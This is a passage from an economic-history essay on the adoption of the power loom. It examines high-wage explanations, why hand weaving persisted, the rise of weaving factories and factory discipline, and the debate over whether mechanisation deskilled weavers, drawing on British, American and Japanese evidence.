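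Kelly and colleagues conclude that high wages were a "powerful disincentive" to mechanisation. This is a strong objection to the idea that textile machinery spread where labour in general was expensive, but a weaker one to Allen's account of the power loom, which depends on weavers' pay around 1800. Lancashire could have had poorly paid labourers in the 1760s and well-paid weavers in 1800, and most textile jobs in 1831 were not in power weaving.

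Another objection is that high wages do not necessarily make labour expensive. In *Precocious Albion*, Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda (2014) argue that British workers were stronger and more skilled than workers on the Continent, so an employer got more work for his money. In a preliminary draft, Kelly and colleagues add that many inventions of the period, such as gas lighting, were new products rather than ways to save labour. But they accept that cotton machinery replaced workers, in weaving as well as spinning. And hand weavers' pay rose in the boom because merchants were competing for them, not because they had become much more productive.

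In *Losing the thread*, Humphries and Schneider (2020) use wage records to dispute Allen's claim that hand spinners were well paid before machines replaced them. The two sides are closer on weaving, since Allen agreed in his reply to their earlier work that the power loom cut costs partly by replacing highly paid men with low-paid women.

Both explanations can be right for the power loom. High wages help explain why anyone would run a loom as slow as Horrocks's, and skilled mechanics made it faster.

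### How quickly power looms spread

Allen collected counts of the power looms in Britain and estimated what share of the country's cotton cloth they wove. He worked out how much yarn British weavers used, then multiplied the number of power looms by the output of each. From 1835 onwards he instead started from the number of hand weavers and assumed that each wove 300 pounds of yarn a year. The shares are therefore approximate.

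| Year | Power looms | Share of cotton cloth woven by power |
|---|---|---|
| 1813 | 2,400 | 1 per cent |
| 1820 | 14,150 | 10 per cent |
| 1832 | 100,000 | 55 per cent |
| 1835 | 108,894 | 71 per cent |
| 1845 | 225,000 | 95 per cent |
| 1850 | 249,627 | 97 per cent |
| 1860 | 400,000 | 100 per cent (rounded) |

In 1820 there were about seventeen handlooms for every power loom. The number of power looms grew rapidly after that, when hand weavers' pay had already fallen a long way. Allen's model can reconcile this timing with the idea that high pay made the power loom worthwhile. Falling pay made hand-woven cloth cheaper, so a power loom had to run faster to compete. By the early 1820s power looms had roughly reached the speed they needed, and they kept getting faster.

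Historians disagree about when the power loom became clearly cheaper. In 1978, G. N. von Tunzelmann concluded from the costs of weaving cambric, a plain cotton cloth, that hand weaving could still compete in the mid-1830s. He argued that power weaving became clearly cheaper only in the 1840s, when high-pressure steam engines reduced the cost of power. Lyons objected in 1987 that von Tunzelmann had assumed each weaver ran one power loom instead of two. Von Tunzelmann accepted that Lyons had better data but was not convinced that he should have assumed two looms.

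Allen agrees with Lyons, and calculates that by the mid-1830s power looms were fast enough to be cheaper than hand weaving even if each weaver tended only one. Guest's 1823 account and the table Baines printed also show weavers tending at least two looms, so Lyons's assumption seems safer.

Some manufacturers chose power looms even when the cloth cost slightly more. According to *The Industrial Revolution*, an economic history that draws on official reports of 1839–40, a power-loom manufacturer could promise to finish an order on time. An employer of cottage weavers could not tell within two or three weeks when all his cloth would come back.

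### Why handlooms lasted

Britain still had about 227,000 handloom cotton weavers in 1832, when power looms were already making more than half the cloth. One reason so many remained is that merchants cut what they paid for each piece, and many weavers accepted the lower rate because they disliked the factory or had no better work. Merchants could then sell hand-woven cloth at the new low price without buying machinery. *The Industrial Revolution* quotes an official named Symons, who reported in 1839 that power looms could have woven many of the cloths still made by hand, and that only the "exceedingly low rate of wages" kept that work on the handloom.

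Other cloths were harder to weave by power. A mill made its money by running the same plain cloth for as long as possible. Small orders and frequent pattern changes meant stopping the looms to set them up again, while the building, engine and staff cost as much as before. Paisley shawls, for example, changed pattern with fashion, and as late as 1840 people doubted that any machine would be able to make such goods. Fine cloth was also difficult at first because delicate yarn broke more easily, and loom-makers took decades to adapt the power loom to finer and finer weaves.

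Handlooms also improved. The dandy loom was a handloom with a ratchet that wound on the cloth each time the weaver swung the batten, so the weaver no longer had to stop to do it. Radcliffe brought out a version with a cast-iron frame in about 1802. Weavers often worked dandy looms in small workshops, where they paid 10½d. a week in rent. In 1825 they could expect to earn about 5s. a week.

The historian Geoffrey Timmins reports that the dandy loom raised a weaver's output by half. The good weaver in Allen's model could not have gained that much, because going from 65 picks a minute to about 98 would have left almost no time for mending threads or changing bobbins. The gain was probably largest for ordinary weavers, who lost more time to stoppages and uneven cloth.

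Finally, handlooms were useful as spare capacity. In Allen's model mill, the engineer, mechanics, warehousemen and other permanent staff cost £8 13s. a week at 1818 wages, however little cloth the looms made. A manufacturer who used both methods could buy only as many power looms as he could keep busy all year, and give out yarn to home weavers when orders rose. When trade was slack, he stopped giving out yarn, and the weavers bore the cost of their idle looms.

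## Why weaving moved into factories

Cotton factories had existed for about forty years before many weavers worked in them. Arkwright and his imitators built spinning mills from the 1770s, and Acemoglu and Johnson report that these mills employed several hundred people at first and that some soon employed more than 1,000. The yarn then went out to weavers in their homes. In 1817 factories employed only about 10,000 weavers, while Allen puts the number of hand weavers in that decade at nearly 250,000.

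The power loom brought weaving into the factory system that spinning mills already used. A manufacturer who bought power looms in 1820 could copy the mills' buildings, shafting and fixed hours. But a loom, unlike a large spinning machine, fitted easily in a cottage and needed only one person to tend it, so it is less obvious why weaving had to move into factories too.

### The engine and the dressing machine

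A weaver's arms and legs had been enough to drive a handloom. A power loom took only about a tenth of a horsepower, but a steam engine that small was not worth building. The ten-horsepower engine in Allen's model mill drove 100 looms, which all had to stand near it because shafts and belts carried the power to them.

Axel Leijonhufvud's essay *Capitalism and the Factory System* (1986) sets out a common explanation for the move into factories. Early steam engines wasted so much heat that they had to be large and stay in one place, so anyone who wanted steam power had to bring the workers to the engine. Leijonhufvud was not satisfied with this explanation and, according to Langlois (2020), asked why factories survived once small electric motors could drive a single machine anywhere. But factories could have outlived their original cause, so the engine could still have been the reason in 1820.

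Workers who shared an engine without working for its owner provide better evidence. Sheffield's cutlery grinders rented a place at a powered wheel and kept their own hours. Clark (2003), in *Factory Discipline*, a chapter for economics students, reports that this system lasted at least forty years, into the 1890s, when rent for power and space came to almost a third of a grinder's net wage. Silk weavers in Coventry also tried power looms in workshops before factories took over. The need to share an engine explains why power looms stood together, but not why one employer ran them all and set the hours.

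The dressing machine is a similar case. In Allen's model mill each one served 25 looms, so a family with two power looms could never have kept one busy. But a merchant could prepare warps in one place and send them out. Allen notes that manufacturers already wound the warp onto the beam before giving it to a home weaver. The warping machine in his calculations could prepare 22,500 pieces a year, enough for about 213 good hand weavers working at home. Keeping the preparatory machines next to the looms was convenient but not essential.

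### Yarn, quality and deadlines

A merchant who put out yarn to home weavers did not see the work until the weaver brought back the cloth. By then he could only accept the piece, dock the pay or refuse to give out more work. According to an 1840 report quoted in *The Industrial Revolution*, the master of a factory inspected the work every day and could check that weavers had understood his instructions. Factory weavers also had fewer arguments with the foreman and did not lose "hours and days" waiting for him to see them, according to the report.

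Late work was an old problem. In 1749 Parliament gave home workers in the woollen trade twenty-one days to finish and return their work, and in 1777 it cut this to eight days. In *What Do Bosses Do?*, the economist Stephen Marglin (1974) describes these laws as employers' first attempt to get more regular work out of people they could not watch. Marglin's essay started a long argument about why factories exist, and Nichols (1980) reprinted part of the essay in *Capital and Labour*.

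Theft was a more serious worry, because yarn made up about two-thirds of the price of a piece of printer's cloth in Allen's model. A weaver could keep some of the yarn, or sell or pawn the unfinished cloth. Home workers in the woollen trade sometimes swapped good wool for bad, or wetted the wool to make up the weight. An Act of 1777 allowed searches of workers' homes on mere suspicion, and a worker found with suspicious goods had to prove his innocence.

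In 1824 a correspondent of the *Blackburn Mail* claimed that embezzlement affected at least a sixth of cotton production. He proposed either power looms or workshops full of handlooms, to keep the yarn on the employer's premises. Because he was arguing for a change, and Marglin does not say how the correspondent arrived at the figure, it is probably best to treat it as a measure of how annoyed some employers were.

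Berg (1988), in *Will the Real Bosses Please Stand Up*, summarises the economist Oliver Williamson's 1980 argument that factories prevailed because they were cheaper to organise. He said they needed smaller stocks and less transport, and made quality easier to control. Weaving factories did make these savings, but home weaving survived for decades despite them.

### Who gained from fixed hours?

An idle handloom cost its owner very little, but in Allen's model mill the buildings and machinery cost about £90 for each weaver with two looms. Running the looms for longer spread that cost over more pieces of cloth, so mills fixed the working hours. Economists and historians have argued ever since about whether fixing the hours was the main purpose of the factory or a consequence of the machines.

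Marglin argued that the key to the factory's success was "the substitution of capitalists' for workers' control of the production process". Under the putting-out system, he said, workers had lost control of the product but still decided when to work and how hard, and many chose to work less when pay rose. This suited the workers but not the merchants, who wanted more cloth. In 1769 the travel writer Arthur Young found Manchester's cotton manufacturers agreed that "their best friend is high provisions", meaning that expensive food kept people at work. Marglin did not regard the factory as a gain in efficiency, because it got more cloth by getting more labour out of people.

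Marglin's best evidence comes from factories that used the same tools as cottage workers. Woollen manufacturers in the early 1800s moved spinning onto their own premises, though the spinners kept using jennies. Benjamin Gott, a large Yorkshire manufacturer, used steam to prepare wool and to thicken finished cloth, but for twenty-five years his spinners and weavers worked by hand in the same factory. Marglin also cites John Wyatt and Lewis Paul, who built spinning machines much like Arkwright's in the 1740s but whose ventures failed. Edward Cave, one of their backers, set up a mill at Northampton under licence. When Wyatt visited it in 1743, only four of the five frames ran regularly, for lack of workers, and the mill's manager soon afterwards hung up handkerchiefs as prizes for the girls who spun most. This evidence is weaker because nobody really knows why these ventures failed.

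David Landes replied to Marglin in 1986. He accepted that employers wanted more control, but pointed out that home production was cheap and had long been competitive, so factories could displace it only by cutting costs substantially. He attributed the success of British factories to "not the wish, but the muscle", meaning machines and engines.

Berg criticises both of them. Landes wrote that Arkwright's water frame was a powered factory machine from the start, but the version he patented in 1769 was small and had a handle. A replica in London's Science Museum spins well by hand. The historian R. L. Hills suspected that Arkwright himself decided to license the machine only in lots of a thousand spindles, because people with small versions at home would have copied it. If so, he put the water frame in mills to protect his patent.

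Berg argues that Marglin paid too little attention to the machine, which was itself a way of controlling work. On a power loom, for example, the engine set the speed, whereas a handloom weaver chose how fast to throw the shuttle even if an overseer kept them on the bench all day.

Allen's figures give a rough idea of how much the longer hours mattered. In a 72-hour week, two of Horrocks's looms made 1.6 times as much cloth as a good hand weaver. If the mill had run for only the hand weaver's 47.5 hours, they would have made 1.08 times as much, which would hardly have paid for an engine. By 1836, two looms at 100 picks a minute would have made about three times as much as the hand weaver even in the shorter week. This suggests that Marglin is right about the first power looms, which needed the longer hours to compete. Landes has the better explanation for the 1830s, when the machine alone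 would have given the mill a large lead.

### Did weavers hire their own overseers?

Gregory Clark, an economic historian, accepts Marglin's view that discipline made people work harder, but thinks that workers gained from it. He compared early nineteenth-century workers who used the same techniques inside and outside factories. Factories paid about 17 per cent more for each unit of work, and their workers earned about 60 per cent more a week, which implies that they did roughly a third more work (1.6 ÷ 1.17 ≈ 1.37).

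The usual explanation for strict factory hours, that workers depend on each other and so must all be there at once, seems inadequate. Clark compares two imaginary weaving mills where each weaver works 66 hours a week. One has fixed eleven-hour days. The other opens for 13.2 hours a day and lets weavers come and go, provided they finish their week's work. The second mill needs more coal, more supervision and larger stocks of half-finished goods, but Clark estimates the extra cost at only about 3 per cent of wages. Avoiding this cost would not justify paying workers 17 per cent more per piece.

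Clark argues that strict discipline was justified because it got more cloth from each loom. He estimates that this let a strict weaving mill pay up to 25 per cent more per piece, but that estimate looks too high. He puts capital costs in power weaving at 35 per cent of wages in 1840. On that figure, a third more output per loom would have saved about 12 or 13 per cent of the wage bill, slightly less than the 14.5 per cent or so that the higher piece rate cost. A strict mill would have gained overall only because it also saved 3 per cent on coal, supervision and stocks. Still, expensive looms gave mills a reason to be strict that handloom owners did not have.

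Other trades fit this pattern. Potters used little expensive machinery and kept their own hours into the twentieth century, even though they depended on each other more than weavers did. A single piece of pottery could pass through 29 pairs of hands. In 1795, Henry Houldsworth let the spinners in his Manchester hand-spinning factory take it easy on Monday and Tuesday and catch up later. By 1816 he enforced a 75-hour week in his powered mills in Scotland, but still let the women who picked over the cotton by hand come and go.

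Clark suggests that workers lacked the self-control to put in the extra hours on their own. Starting five minutes late makes no visible difference to Saturday's pay, so a worker can always justify another five minutes. A fine or a locked gate removes the temptation. In the earlier journal article, also called *Factory Discipline* (1994), he wrote that workers "effectively hired capitalists to make them work harder."

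Clark admits that the part about self-control is speculation, and there are other reasons to doubt it for weavers. He argues that mills had to compete for workers, since the parish of Manchester alone had 182 working cotton mills in 1838. But a weaver choosing among mills with much the same rules had not necessarily chosen those rules. Many factory weavers were also in their teens, and their parents may have chosen for them. Many hand weavers accepted lower and lower pay rather than go into a factory, which would be surprising if they had wanted to hire an overseer.

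### Handlooms under one roof

Before power looms were worth using, some employers gathered handloom weavers into sheds, where they could watch them work. The sheds had no engine, so they are the closest thing to a test of whether supervision alone could make a weaving factory profitable.

Marglin draws on a history of handloom weaving that cites newspaper notices of handloom sheds from the 1780s and 1790s. A few held 150 or 200 looms, and a considerable number held at least 20. Rossendale, in east Lancashire, had at least thirty weaving shops between 1815 and 1830. The looms were the same as those in cottages, so Marglin seems right to conclude that the owners' profits cannot have come from better technique. *The Industrial Revolution* describes handloom sheds around 1840 as a common addition to spinning mills, and says the weavers in them "had little to complain of" compared with those at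 home.

Some weavers hated the factories. In 1838 Thomas Exell of Gloucestershire complained that clothiers had driven weavers from their houses and gardens "to work as prisoners in their factories". He was talking about a clothier's workshop that had handlooms and jennies but no power looms.

Yet handloom sheds never came close to replacing home weaving, though they had more than thirty years to do so before the power loom became a serious competitor. Some handloom factories in cotton and silk were still doing well in 1840, so Clark goes too far in saying that they failed, but his explanation for their limited success is convincing. Handlooms were so cheap that an owner saved little by getting more cloth out of each one. Unlike a merchant with home weavers, he also had to pay for a building and probably offer weavers something extra to give up their freedom.

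The test is imperfect because many of these workshops hardly supervised anyone. Clark describes handloom shops that charged weavers rent and left them alone, as the dandy-loom shops often did. Knitting workshops had the same arrangement. In the 1840s their owners let out a frame worth 120s. for 1s. a week, and since the rent was the same however much the knitter made, a slow worker was as profitable as a fast one. Langlois argues that a building full of independent contractors is closer to putting-out than to a factory. Marglin could find no count of handloom sheds, let alone of how many enforced fixed hours. The best guess is that supervision was worth paying for in some places and for some cloths, but became worthwhile almost everywhere only with the power loom.

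### A day in the weaving shed

Before the Factory Acts began to limit hours, a weaver in a power-loom mill worked 12 to 14 hours a day, six days a week. A bell called people in, and the looms started and stopped with the engine. Overlookers, the mill's foremen, watched the weavers and dealt with anyone who was idle or absent.

Weavers usually earned by the piece, so a slow weaver already earned less, but employers fined them as well. One cotton mill's records from 1805 to 1813 list fines for "Idleness & looking thro' window", for dancing, for sending out for ale and for "Terrifying S. Pearson with her ugly face". The heaviest penalties were for lateness. Clark gives two hours' wages as a typical fine for being five minutes late, far more than the delay can have cost the mill. In 1863 one employer fined power-loom weavers 18d., about eight hours' pay, for being ten minutes late.

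Some Lancashire sheds had a way to enforce punctuality without fines. Spare weavers came to the mill each morning and took over the looms of anyone who was late. At one shed, a weaver who arrived five minutes after the start lost her looms for the day.

Much of this evidence comes from after 1850, when mills had had a long time to settle their rules. The first power-loom sheds may have been less strict. The rules also did not make all weavers equally productive. Clark cites a shed in 1923 where thirteen experienced weavers each ran three looms on the same cloth for the same hours. The best got 93 per cent of the possible output and the worst 70 per cent, so the best could have come in two and a half hours late every day and still matched the worst.

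### Waltham and Lowell

In Massachusetts, factory owners went further and put the whole process, from raw cotton to finished cloth, on one site. Francis Cabot Lowell, a Boston merchant, visited Britain in 1811 and studied the Manchester mills. Britain had banned the export of textile machines and plans, so he memorised what he saw. With the mechanic Paul Moody he built a power loom, and in 1814 the Boston Manufacturing Company began weaving at Waltham, on the Charles River. According to *Lowell*, a history of these mills in Invention & Technology magazine, the company raised $400,000, more than ten times the capital of an average mill in nearby Rhode Island. By 1820 it had 5,376 spindles and 175 power looms. A typical Rhode Island mill had fewer than 1,000 spindles and still sent its yarn out to handloom weavers.

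The mill ran on water power, so the river limited its size. When the company had used all the power the Charles could supply, its investors moved to a 32-foot waterfall on the Merrimack and built a new town there, named after Lowell. The first mill opened in 1823, and by 1836 the town had 22 mills with about 6,800 workers.

Finding those workers was harder than finding power. Men in New England could farm their own land, and few wanted factory work. The company recruited their daughters instead. In 1824 it offered them cash wages of $2.25 to $4 a week and deducted $1.25 for board. The young women lived in company boardinghouses, two to a bed, under a matron, and had to go to church. Bells rang for work and meals from 4.30 in the morning until 7 at night, with half an hour each for breakfast and dinner.

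This looks more like Clark's bargain than most British mills do, because many of the women could go home to a farm and said they preferred the mill. Harriet Farley, a minister's daughter, went there to avoid becoming a teacher. But the employers could change the terms. In February 1834 they cut piece rates by 12 to 25 per cent, and about a sixth of the women walked out but returned within days. In October 1836 the companies raised the charge for board, and about 2,500 workers formed an association to resist. Two of the companies seem to have reversed the increase.

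Waltham also shows that a weaving factory did not have to grow out of the putting-out system. Its owners had water power, a great deal of money and a machine that let them weave their own yarn, with no home weavers to discipline or stolen yarn to recover.

### Learning to run a mill

A manufacturer could have a good machine without knowing how to run a factory. Juhász, Squicciarini and Voigtländer (2020), in *Technology Adoption and Productivity Growth*, studied this problem in French cotton spinning, which moved from homes into factories in the same period. They collected surveys of individual plants from around 1800 and the 1840s, and compared spinning mills with ironworks and paper mills. All three industries adopted new techniques, but only the spinners were new to large plants, where ironworkers and papermakers had worked for centuries.

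In 1806 some French spinning mills were far more productive than others. By 1840 average productivity had risen by 82 per cent, mostly because the worst mills had closed and better ones had opened. Productivity also rose by 68 per cent in metalworking and 33 per cent in papermaking, but in those industries the weak and strong plants improved together.

The researchers think early mill owners were experimenting with factory layouts. At first there was almost no pattern in how many floors a mill had or how square it was, but later most owners settled on similar designs. Mills that opened later did better, even allowing for their newer machines. If the main difficulty had been learning to use the machines, older firms should have had the advantage. Early mills were also more productive if they stood near other productive mills, which suggests that owners copied their neighbours.

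Weaving mills probably went through some of the same trial and error. At Lowell the looms originally stood on the top floor, but the company moved them to the ground floor when their vibration began to threaten the building. A good loom could lose money in a badly planned mill, so the failure of an early weaving business does not prove that its looms were bad. But British owners who took up power weaving after 1803 had thirty years of spinning mills to learn from, so they may have made fewer mistakes than the French spinners. Juhász and colleagues also compared factories only with other factories, so their results cannot show how much a weaving mill gained over weavers at home.

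## Did power looms need less skill?

People have long disagreed about how much weavers had to learn to run power looms. In 1835 Andrew Ure, a Scottish chemist who admired factories, predicted that "mere overlookers of machines" would eventually replace skilled workers. Atack, Margo and Rhode (2023) quote him in *De-skilling* as an early commentator on what economists now call deskilling, a fall in the skill that work requires.

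The word can refer to four different things:

- how long the job takes to learn
- how much it pays
- whom employers hire to do it
- whether the skills people already have keep their value

Workers who knew the old job can be ruined if employers give the new one to other people, even when the new job takes just as long to learn.

### How hard was hand weaving?

The historian Duncan Bythell, who published a book on the cotton handloom weavers in 1969, called it a fallacy that cotton weaving was a skilled trade. *The Impact of Technological Change on Labor* (Okazaki, 2021) quotes his evidence that people at the time reckoned three weeks was enough to teach an ordinary labourer imprisoned in the New Bailey to weave calico. Bythell made an exception for "the fancy branches" (patterned and other difficult cloths). He thought weavers earned good wages in the boom years because there were too few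 of them.

Three weeks cannot have made anyone a good weaver. Guest's figures suggest a wide range of ability, since a man who wove very well produced more than twice as much as the average handloom. Part of that gap came from illness and housework, but part must have come from practice. People seem to have picked up the basics of plain weaving quickly and then spent years getting better at it.

Acemoglu and Johnson write in their introduction that power looms displaced "skilled and well-compensated artisan weavers", but a few pages later they call weaving a trade "that was easily learned". Each description fits some hand weavers. A Paisley shawl weaver was clearly an artisan, while a former spinner who took up calico in the 1790s probably was not. Power looms took over plain cotton first, so most of the weavers they competed with in the early decades did the easier work.

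Allen, like Bythell, attributes the high pay of the boom to a shortage of weavers. A shortage can raise pay even for an easy skill, but newcomers soon learn it and the pay advantage disappears.

### Who worked the power looms?

Most power-loom weavers were women and teenagers. Mills paid them less than hand weavers had earned in the boom. In 1818 a woman earned 11s. a week, according to Allen.

Power-loom weaving could have been skilled work even though mills hired women and children to do it. Women and children had also woven at home, on the same handlooms as the men. Employers paid women less than men for most kinds of work, skilled or not, so a mill had a good reason to hire women even if training them took a while.

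Employers may also have preferred young people because they adapted to factories more easily. *Child Labor and the Division of Labor* (Galbi, 1994) argues that the early English cotton factories hired mostly children because adults who had never worked in a factory were relatively unproductive there. As the industry grew, more adults gained factory experience. The share of children in the workforce fell significantly before Parliament passed any effective law against child labour in the early 1830s. Most of these early factories were spinning mills, but an adult hand weaver who applied to a weaving mill in 1820 would have had the same disadvantage.

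Pay is an even less reliable guide to skill than age or sex. By 1825 hand weavers with the improved dandy loom could expect only about 5s. a week, whereas a generation earlier hand weavers had earned more than 11s. Unless mill wages had more than halved since 1818, power-loom weavers now earned more than hand weavers. Hand weaving was no easier to learn in 1825 than in 1800, yet judging by wages would make it the more skilled job in 1800 and the less skilled one in 1825.

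### What a beginner had to learn

A beginner on a power loom was slow to change shuttles, mend threads and notice faults. Bessen measures the effect by the loom's utilisation, the share of working time it runs. A loom that can make four yards an hour makes three if it runs 75 per cent of the time. He writes that a new weaver might manage only 20 per cent, which would be less than a yard an hour.

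Bessen gives 75 per cent as an illustration, not a measured average. It is realistic for an experienced weaver, since Clark's experienced weavers of 1923 produced between 70 and 93 per cent of the possible output.

Bessen's engineering model relates utilisation to the interruptions that stop a loom:

u = 1 / (1 + s × Σ (T + I) / R)

Here u is utilisation and s is the loom's speed in picks a minute. For each kind of stoppage, R is the number of picks between one stoppage and the next, T is the number of minutes the weaver takes to deal with it, and I is the number of minutes the loom stands idle before she starts. Σ means the sum over every kind of stoppage. A faster loom empties its shuttles and breaks its threads more often, so it needs a quicker weaver to keep it running for the same share of the day.

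Putting Bessen's task times into the formula gives an idea of what beginners were doing wrong. On a Lowell loom of 1835 running at 130 picks a minute, changing shuttles, mending threads, repairing smashes, taking off cloth and fitting new warps would together have stopped the loom for about six seconds for every minute it ran. Utilisation would therefore have been about 90 per cent, before allowing for time spent turning the loom back or waiting for a weaver who was busy at another loom.

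A loom that runs 20 per cent of the time stands still for four minutes for every minute it runs, about forty times as long as an experienced weaver's loom. Working slowly could hardly explain this difference alone. Beginners must also have caused stoppages, or noticed faults so late that a small repair had become a large one, and Bessen mentions both.

Two looms running at this speed with 20 per cent utilisation would together have made 52 picks a minute, fewer than the 65 of a good handloom weaver. At 75 per cent utilisation, they would have made 195. A mill full of beginners would therefore have gained little from its expensive machines.

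Power-loom weaving clearly took skill, but these figures do not show whether it took more than hand weaving. A comparison would require knowing how much cloth beginners made on the handloom, and the estimate from the New Bailey prison gives only the time needed to learn the basics.

### Why skill could matter more on a machine

Bessen (2011), in *Was Mechanization De-Skilling?*, combined this kind of model with records of individual weavers. He found that mechanisation eliminated some tasks and the skills they required, but raised the return to skill on the remaining tasks.

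A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose a weaver spends twenty minutes on each yard of cloth, fifteen working the loom by hand and five dealing with stoppages. If she learns to deal with stoppages twice as fast, she saves two and a half minutes per yard and weaves about 14 per cent more cloth. If a machine takes over the hand work, the same improvement cuts her time per yard from five minutes to two and a half, so she can make twice as much cloth, provided she has enough looms to keep her busy.

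Bessen, using American evidence, also found that weavers learned a great deal on the job and that their skill grew as machines took over more tasks. Their wages rose too, but only "eventually", so an early power-loom weaver could have become much better at the job without earning much more.

### A third loom at Lowell

In 1842 the textile firms at Lowell began giving each weaver three looms instead of two. Bessen (2003), in *Technology and Learning by Factory Workers*, treats this as a turning point. Until then the weavers had mostly been literate farmers' daughters who stayed only for a time. According to Invention & Technology, weavers in 1836 earned some of the highest pay open to women. After 1842 the firms hired more local people, including Irish workers and others who could not read.

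The workforce was becoming less skilled as measured by schooling, but Bessen found that learning on the job mattered a great deal. Literate weavers learned the new technology faster, but local weavers stayed longer. A beginner made less cloth while she learned, so the mill recovered the cost of training her only if she stayed long enough to become good. Bessen calculates that these changes would have been unprofitable before 1842. The advantage of literacy shrank over time, and the firms slowly changed their policies to get more out of experienced workers.

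Mill owners could not have got the same result just by giving each weaver more looms. Threads break at random, so the more looms a weaver had, the more often two of them stopped at once. If looms had stopped only when their shuttles ran out, she could have staggered the stops and walked from one loom to the next, and an exact number of looms would have filled her time.

Bessen simulated this and found that mills could save little labour by adding looms. By his main estimate, a doubling of wages relative to the cost of looms would have justified only about 8 per cent more looms per weaver. Going from two looms to three is an increase of 50 per cent, so something else had to change as well.

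*More Machines, Better Machines…or Better Workers?* (Bessen, 2012) extended the argument to the whole nineteenth century. Changes in wages and other prices explained little of the growth in cloth woven per hour of work. Much of the growth came from better workers, who spent less time watching their looms, rather than from inventions.

Some of this gain may have come from harder work rather than greater skill. A weaver with three looms has less time to watch each one, whether or not she has become better at the job. But an inexperienced weaver who stopped watching would soon have had smashes and faulty cloth, so experience probably explains a good part of the gain.

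### Higher pay in Japanese silk factories

In Britain the power loom and the weaving factory spread together, which makes it hard to separate their effects. In Fukui, a region on the Sea of Japan, many weavers moved into factories before they used power looms. Fukui's main product was habutae, a plain silk cloth for export. By about 1905 nearly half of its weavers worked in factories with ten or more workers, and nearly all of these factory weavers used handlooms. Most of those factories had switched to power looms by 1914.

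Okazaki used official yearbooks to follow 1,361 of these factories from 1904 to 1914. He compared each factory's wages before and after it adopted power, allowing for changes in pay in the surrounding area. Women, who did most of the weaving, earned about 11 per cent more per day with power looms. Wages in these factories had shown no particular trend beforehand, and the increase lasted at least three years.

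Women weavers there earned by the piece, and Okazaki cites two reports from the time on what they made:

| Report | Loom | Pieces a month | Pay per piece | Earnings a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1910 | One handloom | 6 | 1.1 yen | 6.6 yen |
| 1910 | Two power looms | 15 | 0.6 yen | 9.0 yen |
| 1913 | One handloom | 3 to 4 | 1.0 yen | 3 to 4 yen |
| 1913 | Two power looms | 16 | 0.5 yen | 8.0 yen |

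Employers cut the rate per piece by about half, but weavers made so many more pieces that they still earned more. The gaps in the table are much wider than 11 per cent, perhaps because the reports compare typical weavers across the district, while Okazaki compares each factory with itself.

To explain the higher pay, Okazaki adapted a model that other economists had devised for computers:

Q = (L + P)^(1−β) × N^β

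Q is the amount of cloth, L is the routine labour of working a loom by hand, P is the work of power looms, and N is non-routine labour such as mending threads. The number β, between 0 and 1, sets how much the non-routine labour counts. L and P are added because either can replace the other, and their sum is combined with N by multiplication because cloth needs both routine and non-routine work. When power looms become cheaper, factories use more of them and need more people to mend threads, so pay for mending rises. Pay for working a loom by hand falls until it is no higher than the cost of using a machine.

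Okazaki concludes that historians should revise the view that power looms reduced the skill that weavers needed. He argues that if both kinds of loom had needed the same kind of worker, competition for jobs would have evened out the pay.

His later paper with two colleagues, *Factory Automation, Labor Demand, and Market Dynamics* (Kawaguchi, Okazaki and Zhu 2025), suggests another explanation. It uses the same yearbooks to compare factories that adopted power looms with others in the same town or village. Adopting factories kept about the same number of women and increased the number of men by roughly half, mainly by hiring mechanics. Pay rose by around 10 per cent for both women and men, while each weaver's output rose two- or threefold.

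Kawaguchi and colleagues think pay rose so little because employers had enough power over local workers to keep most of the gain. If they are right, the extra 10 per cent was partly a small share of larger profits, so it isn't a reliable measure of how much more skilled the weavers had become. The increase in mechanics is clearer evidence of demand for new skills, though each factory afterwards had only about five men, compared with about twenty-one women.

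### What job titles can show

De Pleijt and Weisdorf (2015), in *Human Capital Formation from Occupations*, looked for deskilling in people's occupations. They classified more than 30,000 English men by the skill their jobs required, using job titles from the marriage, baptism and burial registers of 26 parishes between 1550 and 1850. The share of unskilled men rose from 20 per cent in the late sixteenth century to 39 per cent in the early nineteenth, mostly because semi-skilled manual work declined. In manufacturing, there were fewer weavers, tanners and smiths. Highly skilled trades such as building machinery grew a little, but not enough to offset this decline.

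The registers recorded an occupation for only 13 per cent of men in the late sixteenth century, compared with 69 per cent in the early nineteenth. If the clergy at first wrote down only the better trades and later included labourers, the workforce would seem to lose skill even if its actual skills had not changed. De Pleijt and Weisdorf checked this by using only the years in which at least 95 per cent of men had a stated occupation, and still found deskilling.

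Their result is convincing for England as a whole, but it has little to do with the power loom. The share of unskilled men was already rising in the eighteenth century, and some of the increase came from farming, where labourers on large farms replaced men with small holdings. None of the study's 26 parishes is in Lancashire or Cheshire. The study also covers only men, so it leaves out the young women who ran most power looms.

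Atack and colleagues compared single steps of production, rather than whole occupations, using an inquiry into hand and machine labour that the United States Congress ordered in the 1890s. Government agents visited modern factories and recorded each step in making hundreds of products, from files to shoes. They then looked for workshops that still made the same things by hand, or for people who could describe having done so. Atack and colleagues matched 4,398 steps across the two methods and sorted the workers by job title into four levels of skill. In almost 36 per cent of the steps, the workers using the machine method were less skilled than those using the hand method.

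The researchers estimated that the use of powered machines explained only about 16 per cent of the deskilling. A simple comparison of steps with and without power could mislead, because factory owners had chosen which steps to mechanise. For their estimate, the researchers therefore asked a historian of technology to judge, from the verb describing each step, whether a machine could have done it by the end of the century. Machines could cut, sew and stitch, for example, but not oversee or mark.

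The division of labour explained more of the shift to less skilled workers than powered machinery did. A hand shoemaker made the whole shoe, but a factory worker might only cut out linings, which needed no engine. Even among the steps that used no power, a quarter had passed completely from skilled to less skilled workers.

In a mill, other people did the warping and dressing that had been part of the hand weaver's job. The owner of a handloom shed could have divided the work this way without buying power looms.

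These findings are compatible with Bessen's because the two measure different kinds of skill. Atack and colleagues count workers as skilled if their trade required long training or an apprenticeship. By that standard, a machine operator is semi-skilled both on her first day and ten years later, whereas Bessen measures how much she improves over that time. A mill could replace a craftsman with a machine operator and still depend on that operator's experience.

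### What happened to the old skill

Once a power loom could weave the same cloth, a hand weaver's feel for how much force to use was worth very little.

Other parts of the craft were still useful in a mill. Power-loom weavers had to tie broken threads and notice faults, as hand weavers had. Kawaguchi and colleagues cite a Japanese writer who observed in 1913 that women trained on handlooms adapted better to power looms, and that short-sighted employers often overlooked this. Many Fukui weavers could use their experience because their employers kept them on after buying power looms. Even in Fukui, women's employment across the industry fell by 20 to 30 per cent while power looms spread, as factories with low pay and low output closed.

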